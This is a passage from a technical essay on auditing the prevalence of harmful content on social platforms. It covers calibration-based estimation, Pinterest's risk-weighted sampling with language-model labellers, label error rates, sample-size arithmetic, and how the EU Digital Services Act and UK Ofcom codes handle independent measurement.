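Wu and Resnick describe prevalence estimation as two steps, which they call Calibrate-Extrapolate. The auditor first labels a sample from one dataset and estimates its calibration curve, the share of items that are harmful at each score. The auditor then scores a new dataset and infers its prevalence without new labels, assuming that some property of the first dataset also holds in the new one. The Rogan-Gladen method requires the spread of scores among harmful items, and among harmless ones, to stay the same, while calibrated scores require only a stable calibration curve.

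Demotion by score alone, like removal, breaks only the first assumption. If the platform halves the views of everything at a given score, it halves both the harmful and the harmless views, so their ratio stays the same. In the example, 62% of flagged views and 0.41% of unflagged views are harmful. After demotion, 12,900 flagged views and 974,200 unflagged views remain. Applying the calibrated rates to these gives 8,000 + 4,000 harmful views, which is the correct prevalence of 1.22%. Calibrated scores also gave the correct prevalence after removal, 0.41%.

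The second assumption fails if the ranking gives extra views to missed harmful posts because they are engaging. Wu and Resnick note that a calibrated estimate cannot fall outside the range of the calibration curve. If no flagged posts remained, the estimate in this example would be 0.41% no matter how much harm users saw.

In the simulations, a wrong assumption caused larger errors when the classifier was weak. In a dataset where 60% of items were positive and the calibration curve had shifted, the estimate from calibrated scores was 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one. In another dataset, where 33% of items were positive and the curve was stable, a method that wrongly assumed a stable spread of scores produced an estimate of 98% with the weak classifier.

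Wu and Resnick suggest choosing between the assumptions by making each estimate with two independent classifiers. The assumption under which the two estimates agree is more plausible, although classifiers that miss the same posts can agree on a wrong figure. Wu and Resnick also suggest labelling a second sample from the new dataset to see what stayed the same. This is more reliable and also gives a new estimate of prevalence.

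### Pinterest's shortcut for A/B tests

Pinterest's score-based method for A/B tests relies on a stable calibration curve. Xu and colleagues divide scores into ten equal bands and use one labelled sample of the whole platform to estimate what share of views in each band belongs to the category they are measuring. For each experimental group, they multiply those shares by the group's views in each band and add up the results. Sampling in proportion to views alone would have put about 80% of the labels in the lowest band, so they also weight the sampling by score, which gives every band at least about 7% of the labels.

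In theory, this method should have passed the filtering test described earlier. The published thresholds fall exactly between bands, so filtering on the score alone would remove whole bands and leave the make-up of the others unchanged. Yet the scores showed larger falls than fresh labels did.

One possible cause is that the feed replaced the removed items with low-scoring ones that appealed to the same users, so more of the replacements belonged to the category than the calibration implied. Another is that the calibration for the whole platform didn't suit the part where the test took place. For both categories, the score-based estimate was too high in the unfiltered group and too low in the filtered one, which would happen if the scores separated each category less well in that part of the platform than elsewhere. Chance could also have contributed. Xu and colleagues altered the published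 thresholds and figures for confidentiality, so outsiders can't determine the cause or rely on the exact size of the gap.

They recognise the general danger. They reject counting items above a score threshold partly because measuring harm with the signals used for enforcement risks "grading our own homework."

### Sampling views with known probabilities

An auditor can avoid both stability assumptions by labelling a fresh probability sample of the current feed, in which every view has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The simplest version gives every view the same chance, but when a harm is rare, nearly all the labels go to harmless content.

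Pinterest's daily system therefore favours content that looks risky. Dobi and colleagues give each item a weight equal to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant keeps items with very low scores in the draw, and items without a score get the day's median. The system then selects items with probabilities proportional to these weights. A language model examines each selected item alongside the written policy and returns a verdict with a short reason. Finally, the system divides each item's views by its selection probability and calculates

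prevalence = Σ (views ÷ probability) for violating items ÷ Σ (views ÷ probability) for all sampled items

This is inverse-probability weighting, which cancels the effect of the scores on average, so using them to choose the sample isn't double use. Pinterest uses this property as a check when it updates the model that supplies the scores. It runs the measurement with the old scores and the new ones, and the two estimates should agree within sampling error.

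Sampling risky content too heavily makes estimates less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues weighted items for selection by their views times the score raised to some power. A power of 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score, and squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%. With a power of 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with a power of 1. Low-scoring items then had such a small chance of selection that any drawn counted very heavily, and a few of them dominated each estimate.

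The weights can't correct the labelling model's errors, however. If that model misses the same harmful posts as the ranking classifier, those posts stay in the feed and the estimate doesn't count them. Dobi and colleagues say that the labelling model is independent of the models that enforce the rules, and that its labels never trigger action against content or users.

The labelling model can still affect the feed indirectly. Experts study violating items that keep appearing in the samples, and pass what they learn about new threats to enforcement. This is sensible, but it makes Pinterest better at removing the kinds of harm that the labelling model recognises. The kinds it misses will then make up more of the remaining harm, so its sensitivity on the feed will fall. The audit would lose its independence faster if Pinterest trained its ranking classifier on the labelling model's verdicts,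 or used the same model to enforce the rules.

### How many labels an audit needs

After removal, the feed in the million-view example has 974,200 views, of which about 4,000 are harmful. Suppose the classifier's scores still help predict which remaining posts are harmful, and the auditor uses them to divide the views into two groups. The auditor labels 1,000 random views from each group.

| | Views | Harmful share | Harmful labels expected | Views that each label represents |
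|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 24,200 | 10% | 100 | 24.2 |
| Lower scores | 950,000 | 0.166% | 1.66 | 950 |

About 102 of the 2,000 labels are harmful, a raw rate of 5.1%. That rate is twelve times too high because half the labels come from a group with 2.5% of the views. Weighting each label by the number of views it represents gives 100 × 24.2 + 1.66 × 950, or about 4,000 harmful views, which is a prevalence of 0.41%.

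The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

√[Σ (group's share of views)² × q(1 − q) ÷ n]

where q is the harmful share in a group and n is its number of labels. Here it is 0.13 percentage points. With 2,000 labels from a simple random sample it would be 0.14, so dividing the views by score has barely helped. About 97% of the variance comes from the lower-scoring group, where the auditor expects to find only one or two harmful views. Each one found adds 0.1 points to the estimate. In about 19% of samples there would be none, and the estimate would then be around 0.25%.

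Finding many more harmful views doesn't make an estimate much more precise if nearly all of them come from a small part of the feed. The auditor's sample in this example has 12 times as many harmful views as a random sample would, but its standard error is only about 11% smaller. In three of Pinterest's policy areas, using risk scores made the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11 times as high.

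Neyman allocation, which Wu and Resnick mention, makes better use of the scores than an equal split. It gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. That would put about 316 labels in the higher-scoring group and 1,684 in the lower one, and cut the standard error to 0.11 points. A simple random sample would need about 3,700 labels to match that precision. Before the removal, when the flagged group was 62% harmful, 2,000 labels allocated this way would have been as precise as about 7,000 random ones. Sampling by score can still help after the platform has filtered on that score, but much less.

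Checking a claim of zero harm takes far fewer labels than measuring the true level. If prevalence is p, the chance that n random views include at least one harmful view is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a prevalence of 0.41%, that chance reaches 95% with about 730 labels, which would cost about $180 at the crowdworker price mentioned earlier. If all 730 views were harmless, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that prevalence was below about 0.41%. This upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three.

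| True prevalence | Random labels for a 95% chance of finding one harmful view | Random labels to estimate prevalence to within a quarter of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 3,000 |
| 0.41% | 730 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 61,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 610,000 |

(The last column uses a 95% margin of error, and all numbers are rounded.) Pinterest's budgets are within this range. Dobi and colleagues give typical configurations of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day per policy area, which let them detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%.

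### Prediction-powered inference

An auditor with a random labelled sample can also use the classifier's output on all the other views. Prediction-powered inference does this by starting from the labels and adjusting for how typical the sample was. In the version that Fiedler tests,

estimate = harmful share of the sample + k × (share flagged in the whole feed − share flagged in the sample)

where k is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose an auditor labels 2,000 views from the demoted feed and finds that 1.40% are harmful. The classifier flags 1.50% of the sample but only 1.31% of the whole feed, so the sample probably contains slightly too much harm. With k = 1 the estimate becomes 1.40 + 1.31 − 1.50, or 1.21%.

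If the platform has removed everything flagged from a feed, both flagged shares are zero and the estimate is just the harmful share of the labelled sample. The classifier then neither improves nor distorts the estimate, whereas Rogan-Gladen fails. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from prediction-powered inference contained the true value about 95% of the time, whether the classifier was weak or strong. Intervals from Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates missed it too often.

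The method only works if the labels come from the feed the auditor is measuring. It also doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to find posts the classifier missed.

### Errors in the labels

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. If the labeller makes errors, the first equation in this section gives the prevalence it will report, using the labeller's sensitivity and specificity in place of the classifier's. When harm is rare, false alarms matter most. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views and catches 90% of harmful ones would produce an estimate of 0.19%. They therefore write their prompts first to keep false alarms low, and then to catch as many harmful views as possible.

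As earlier examples showed, false alarms usually make an improvement look smaller, while harmful items that both the labeller and the ranking classifier miss make the platform look better than it is.

The Rogan-Gladen estimator can correct for both false alarms and misses if the auditor measures the labeller's error rates on the current feed. Pinterest has people relabel a random subset of each day's sample for this purpose. It reports the uncorrected prevalence internally until the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or until the labelling bias is close to the smallest change it wants to detect.

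These checks can take more human labels than the original audit. At a measured prevalence of 0.41%, showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below a tenth of that level, or 0.041%, would require people to check about 7,300 harmless views without finding a false alarm. If the labelling model misses a tenth of harmful views, those misses are also 0.041% of the feed, and reviewers would need about 7,300 random views for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Auditors who use a language model to save money on labelling still have to pay people to measure its misses.

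Pinterest also maintains a reference set labelled by policy experts (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*). Candidates come from user reports and from the prevalence samples. A model estimates how similar each candidate is to items already in the set, and experts label the least similar ones. The set deliberately includes many rare and difficult cases, so error rates measured on it don't apply to ordinary views. An auditor who used them in the Rogan-Gladen estimator could get a badly wrong prevalence estimate.

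The set is better suited to comparing labellers. On adult content, Tian and colleagues compared several of them with a single non-expert reviewer. (Differences are in percentage points.)

| Labeller | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three non-expert reviewers | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, prompt written to limit false alarms | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +13.5 | +16.5 |

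Changing the prompt moved the same model's sensitivity by almost 24 points. A platform that reworded its prompt could therefore report less harm even if its feed hadn't changed. Newer models may be less affected by wording, and combining them helps. In later tests by Dobi and colleagues, a majority vote of three language models had a sensitivity 5.0 points below a single reviewer's in one policy area and 0.4 points below in another.

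The instructions can also leave a labeller with nowhere to record a problem. For 114 conversations, the language model in Zhang and colleagues' study wrote notes describing faults in the customer's order or its confirmation. In 113 of them, it marked the fault as a problem with "brand voice" because the scoring form had no category for it. A moderation prompt that omits a kind of harm could have the same effect, even if the model recognises the harm.

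Tian and colleagues test the labelling model on the newest items in the reference set to see whether it becomes less accurate as content changes. They also re-run it on an older, fixed version of the set. The content and prompt are the same each time, so any change in the results comes from a technical fault or an unstable model. When a policy changes, experts re-label the set under the new rules to show which kinds of content the definition newly includes or excludes. A similar exercise could have helped to interpret Meta's steady hate-speech prevalence after it relaxed its rules in 2025.

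When an unexpected change in prevalence triggers an alert, Pinterest runs the labelling model on the same items again and sends experts the items labelled violating that most affect the estimate. The experts can remove false positives, but they won't find harm that the model has stopped recognising, because the model labelled those items harmless. Only the random human checks and the reference set could reveal that measured prevalence had fallen for this reason.

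## Audit rules and the separation of measurement from ranking

Most of the checks in the last two sections need data that only the platform has, and platforms have little reason to share it unless the law requires them to. The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act both require large platforms to measure or assess harm, but leave the choice of instrument mostly to the platforms. Neither act explicitly forbids double use or requires platforms to disclose it.

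### What the EU requires platforms to measure

Four articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, matter most here. The last three apply only to the largest services.

| Article | What it requires | Who chooses the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 15, transparency reports | Indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | The platform |
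| 34, risk assessment | A yearly assessment of systemic risks, including how recommender systems affect them | The platform |
| 37, independent audit | A yearly check of compliance by an organisation that the platform hires | The auditor, starting from the platform's benchmarks |
| 40, data access | Data for approved researchers who study systemic risks | The researchers, within the data they obtain |

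An error rate under Article 15 describes a classifier's decisions, not the harm that users see. Wei and colleagues point out that the law also doesn't specify which dataset a platform should test on. The classifier in the million-view example catches 80% of harmful views in the original feed, but none of those left after the platform removes what the classifier flags. A platform could report the 80% without mentioning the harmful views that remain.

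*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard form for these reports, with a section on automated moderation and its accuracy. Platforms had to start collecting data for it in July 2025. A common form makes reports easier to compare, but the comparison is fair only if platforms test on similar posts with similar labels.

DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counting an automated system's records can never reveal its mistakes, because identifying them takes human judgement. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) checked whether Instagram's figures agreed with one another, treating inconsistencies as possible signs of misreporting. Such a check can expose careless or false reporting, but it can also miss a classifier's mistakes, because two figures calculated from the same classifier could agree and both be wrong.

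Article 40 offers a better check. Approved researchers request data through a national regulator, and a platform can ask for changes to a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. To check whether a platform uses the same classifier to train its ranking and audit its harms, researchers could request a random sample of views, with the harm score each post had when it was viewed, and then assign their own labels to the posts.

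### An independent auditor with the platform's benchmarks

Zornetta (2026) considers the Article 37 audits one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because outsiders had long been unable to verify what platforms disclosed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules, which protect the auditor's independence from the platform. For example, the platform may not influence the auditor's choice of methods, and it has to watch for conflicts of interest, such as when the auditor has also tested the platform's moderation systems for internal purposes. But the rules don't require the auditor's measurements to be independent of the platform's classifier.

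Before the audit begins, however, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, along with all its past and present measurements. The auditor must base its criteria on this information. If a platform's benchmark is that its classifier should flag fewer than 0.5% of views, the platform can always meet it by removing everything the classifier flags. An auditor who thinks the benchmark is poor but finds that the platform meets it should give a verdict of "positive with comments", which is still a pass.

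A sceptical auditor can draw its own representative sample, and the platform may not interfere. The regulation also suggests independently reproducing the platform's accuracy figures, scraping data and running adversarial tests. But the auditor has to test compliance directly, rather than test the platform's internal controls, only if it has reasonable doubts or decides that direct tests are necessary. Reproducing an accuracy figure also isn't enough if the auditor uses the platform's labels, because any mistakes in them will affect the new figure too.

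The choice of measure matters most when the auditor assesses a change the platform made to reduce a risk. The regulation calls for comparing how the platform addressed the risk before and after the change. If the platform removed or demoted posts based on their harm scores, a comparison that uses the same scores will exaggerate the improvement.

Two of the regulation's provisions come close to covering double use. One requires the platform to explain its relevant algorithmic systems and how they interact. The auditor should learn from this that a classifier serves both purposes, but the platform doesn't have to tell the public. The other requires the auditor to assess whether the information that the law makes a platform publish is free of material errors or omissions that could make it misleading. An auditor could reasonably treat undisclosed double use as such an omission. But a prevalence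 figure that a company publishes voluntarily isn't clearly covered, unless the company also relies on it in a report that the DSA requires.

In its report, the auditor must list the tests and evidence it planned to use, describe any later changes, and justify its sample sizes and sampling methods. Platforms must publish these reports but can remove confidential information. The most useful detail for a reader is whether the auditor itself labelled a sample of views, because an auditor can't confirm how much harm users saw from interviews, policy documents and the platform's dashboards alone.

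### Recommender tests under the UK codes

In the UK, Ofcom writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* explains that the codes aren't mandatory, but a service that follows them counts as complying with the corresponding duties. Services that take a different approach must show that it complies equally well.

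Ofcom's *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025), in force since March 2025, includes a measure under which certain services should collect safety metrics when they test changes to their recommender systems on the live platform. The purpose is to find out whether a change is likely to expose users to more illegal content. This is the right time to measure harm because it links the measurement to a change in ranking. But the service produces the metric itself. If it counts only posts that its own systems have identified as illegal, a change that increases views of illegal posts those systems missed can pass the test.

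The results may also be left out of the service's formal risk assessment. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* criticises the code because it does not always require the largest and riskiest companies to include product-testing results in that assessment.

Ofcom has decided on the further measures it proposed in June 2025, but as of late November 2026 most are not yet in force. It had already fast-tracked a measure on intimate images in May. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, told Parliament on 16 November that he was laying before it amendments to four codes and one new code. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom may issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

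One of these measures affects ranking directly. *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025) reports that Ofcom originally proposed that services keep possibly illegal content out of recommender feeds until moderation found it legal. Murray's summary of the final version mentions only children's feeds. The measure could protect children, but it also makes it more tempting to use the same classifier for ranking and auditing, because the flags that decide what children see are also the easiest way to count what they saw. The summary doesn't mention any rule on how to measure the result.

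Ofcom also wants to do more than ask services to consider automated tools, and may direct some services to use particular technologies. Murray says Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending proactive technology to more kinds of harm. If many platforms adopted the same detection model, they would miss the same posts, and so would any auditor who used that model to compare the platforms.

Ofcom has measures that don't depend on platforms' classifiers, including its own surveys. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Issues First Statutory Report On Child Safety* (2026) reports that most children in the UK say they came across at least one piece of harmful content in a four-week period. That proportion didn't change significantly in the first nine months after the children's safety duties took effect in July 2025. The figure is a useful but crude check on any claim that children's feeds became much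 safer, because a child who used to see ten harmful posts in four weeks and now sees one still counts as having encountered harm.

### Judging TrustLab's metric

An auditor has to judge a metric before relying on it. *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content* (Resnick, Wu and Park, 2023) evaluates the "discoverability" metric used by TrustLab, a company that had produced a report for the European Commission's Code of Practice. The metric is the share of harmful items among the top five results when someone searches a platform for a sensitive topic. TrustLab hires contractors to open accounts and run the searches, and human raters judge the results. TrustLab paid for the assessment, but the contract left the University of Michigan free to publish it and let TrustLab remove only confidential information.

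The metric doesn't involve double use, because the platform's classifier supplies neither the searches nor the judgements. Resnick and colleagues looked for other weaknesses in the metric's validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to), reliability (whether repeating it would give a similar answer) and robustness to strategic actors (whether a platform could improve its result without changing what real users see).

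The choice of searches is a threat to validity. Using the same searches everywhere makes countries easy to compare but misses local topics, such as an election. Changing the topics can also change the result even when nothing on the platform has changed. For example, if nine topics average 10% harmful results and TrustLab adds one with 20%, the average rises to 11%. Resnick and colleagues suggest an index that works like the Dow Jones stock average. It divides the sum of the ten percentages by 11 instead of 10, which keeps the index at 10%. If the new topic's share later rises to 40%, the index rises to 11.8%.

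They warn against choosing topics for the index on the basis of unusually harmful results. Such topics would tend to enter the index near their peak and become less harmful afterwards, so the index would keep falling. As with the optimizer's curse, selection would make the result look better than it is.

The contractors' accounts also threaten validity, because they have little history and a platform may show them different results than it shows ordinary users. Running the same searches from varied accounts would show how much the results depend on the user.

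Rater errors can also distort the estimate. In one of the assessment's examples, half the items are truly harmful. Raters correctly label 70% of the harmful items and 90% of the harmless ones, so they label only 40% of all items harmful. Resnick and colleagues correct for this by having many people rate a training sample. In that sample, 87.5% of the items labelled harmful and 25% of those labelled harmless turn out to be harmful. Applying those rates brings the estimate back to 50%.

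That correction would have to be repeated as the platform changed. If the true share fell to 20% and raters were as accurate as before, 22% of labels would be "harmful", and applying the old rates would give an estimate of 39%. The estimate would miss more than half of the real improvement. If harm is instead a matter of opinion, a possibility the assessment also considers, the original 40% needs no correction, because it is the share of judgements that an item is harmful.

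TrustLab could test reliability by occasionally repeating the whole process, from choosing topics to labelling results. It could also have different people run the same searches, and collect several labels per item to estimate how much the answer depends on the rater.

Resnick and colleagues compare the way a platform could game an audit to the way Volkswagen's diesel cars turned on their emission controls only during tests. A platform could try to recognise TrustLab's contractors, whose accounts mostly search and rarely post or like anything, and give them sanitised results. One sign of this would be results that have little to do with the search. A platform might also learn TrustLab's usual queries and clean up only those, so Resnick and colleagues suggest adding a few new queries on the same topics each time and comparing the results.

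A few new queries may not be enough to detect a difference in harm rates. Suppose 5% of results are harmful for the old queries and 15% for new ones. Four new queries would return 20 results, three of them harmful on average. But if the rate for new queries were also 5%, three or more would still be harmful about 8% of the time. An auditor would need dozens of new queries, or several rounds, to detect a difference of this size reliably.

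The assessment covers only search, but an auditor could judge a measure of harm in feeds in the same way. The auditor would also need to check whether the labeller makes the same mistakes as the models that ranked the feed. This check would become relevant to TrustLab too if the company replaced its human raters with a language model, an option the assessment considers.

### Separating measurement from ranking inside a company

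Freeman's principle, that a metric can serve measurement or detection but not both, is partly about how a company organises its teams. If the team that changes the ranking also reports the harm, it can benefit from a lower figure. Having a separate team measure the harm removes that incentive only if the company doesn't reward that team based on the figure.

Separate teams can still make the same errors, for example if they hire the same labellers or use the same base model. The measurement team therefore needs its own labels, and the company has to keep them out of the training data of every model that ranks or removes content. Pinterest's rule that measurement labels never trigger action against content is a good start. A company should also keep the labels away from anyone choosing between ranking settings, because repeated choices based on them can gradually fit the ranking to the measure.

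The company should commit to a metric in writing before it changes the ranking. The plan should specify the policy, the labeller and its instructions, the sampling method and the comparison. Otherwise the team can try several metrics and report whichever looks best. If a change has no effect and the team tries five unrelated metrics, there is about a 12% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant fall. If the metric later has to change, the company can run the old and new versions side by side for a while.

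To check a reported fall in harm later, an auditor needs a record of which classifier, threshold, demotion weight, policy and labelling prompt were in use on any given day, and a stored random sample of views from that time. The auditor can then label old and new views under the same rules and see how much of the fall remains. The DSA requires platforms to keep the documents supporting their risk assessments for at least three years, which would be a sensible minimum for these records too.

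The most useful disclosure would be a list of every model that shaped the feed, including retired models whose scores trained the ranking model. The list should appear next to the harm figure, with a note on who labelled the sample and whether they also labelled training data for any of those models. This would take a few sentences and need not reveal thresholds or weights, so it would give little help to people trying to evade moderation. If YouTube had published such a disclosure with its 2019 claim of a 70% fall, readers would know whether that figure involved double use.

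### Publishing the metric or keeping it secret

If an auditor publishes every detail of its method, a platform can optimise for the measure instead of reducing harm. But if the method is secret, the platform can't check whether a bad result was fair, and users can't object to the definition of harm. Secrecy also makes it easier for an auditor to hide poor work or choose searches that favour a client.

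For TrustLab, Resnick and colleagues suggest revealing the topics but not necessarily the queries. They accept that a platform may then concentrate on the published topics, so they suggest including so many sensitive topics that improving the results for all of them would be real progress.

How much an auditor needs to hide depends on what the platform could predict. A platform could easily clean up the results for a list of 50 search queries, so the list has to stay secret while it is in use. The auditor can disclose how it draws a fresh random sample of real views, because the platform still won't know which views the sample will contain. The highest-score rule for groups of equivalent posts is also designed to work when the platform knows it, provided the groups and labels are right.

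A labelling model is harder to make public because a platform that had the model and its prompt could run them on its own posts and find the harmful ones the model misses. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to publish the policy, the sampling method and the labeller's error rates for each kind of content, but show the exact prompt only to the regulator until the audit is over. The auditor could also give the regulator a sealed copy of any secret queries in advance, then publish the queries once it stops using them. Outsiders could then contest the result, though only after some delay.

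Rotating labellers or queries makes a measure harder to learn, but it also makes results harder to compare over time unless each new version overlaps with the old one. Rotation helps little if the labellers all share a blind spot, as language models from different companies sometimes do.

Random checks require less labelling than repeating the whole measurement. Suppose a platform's own labelling is badly wrong on 10% of days. An auditor who picks 20 days at random and relabels enough views from each to notice has an 88% chance of finding at least one bad day. The platform mustn't know the days in advance, and it must have stored the views before the auditor picks the days. A platform whose labelling is slightly wrong every day would be harder to catch, because each check would need many more labels.

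### Costs and private data

Independent measurement is affordable for a large platform, but not always for outsiders. When the prevalence of harm is 0.41%, estimating it to within a quarter of its value takes about 15,000 labels on randomly sampled items, or $3,750 at the crowdworker price used earlier. Doing this for ten policies in each of the EU's 24 official languages would cost about $900,000. Sampling by risk score would reduce the number of labels needed, but trained specialists would charge more for each one. Platforms' terms of service can also raise the cost. They often prohibit bots, which is partly why TrustLab employs people to run its searches.

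Smaller services may not be able to afford this for every policy. They could test for a few serious harms every year and for the others in rotation, or share trained labellers with other services. They could still disclose when they use one classifier for both ranking and auditing, which costs almost nothing.

Privacy limits what an auditor should see. The European Commission's audit rules give auditors access to personal data if they need it, but a list of what someone viewed can reveal their health, religion or politics. To estimate prevalence, an auditor usually needs only the post, the date and the number of views it represents, so the platform can remove the viewer's identity. Labellers need more context to recognise some harms, such as bullying, so they will miss some cases if they have little access to personal data. Storing samples for later audits means keeping posts that their authors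 have since deleted, which is a reason to restrict access to the samples and set a date for destroying them.

Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case, because an outside auditor can't simply collect it and send it to labellers. Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, and the Society for Computers & Law notes that it can block a match without anyone viewing the image. But a platform that counted only matches would report no remaining material once it had blocked them all, even if new images were still spreading. Human review of some matches would find false alarms but not missed images. To estimate how much the system had missed, a small group of legally authorised reviewers would have to examine a random sample of the content it had passed.
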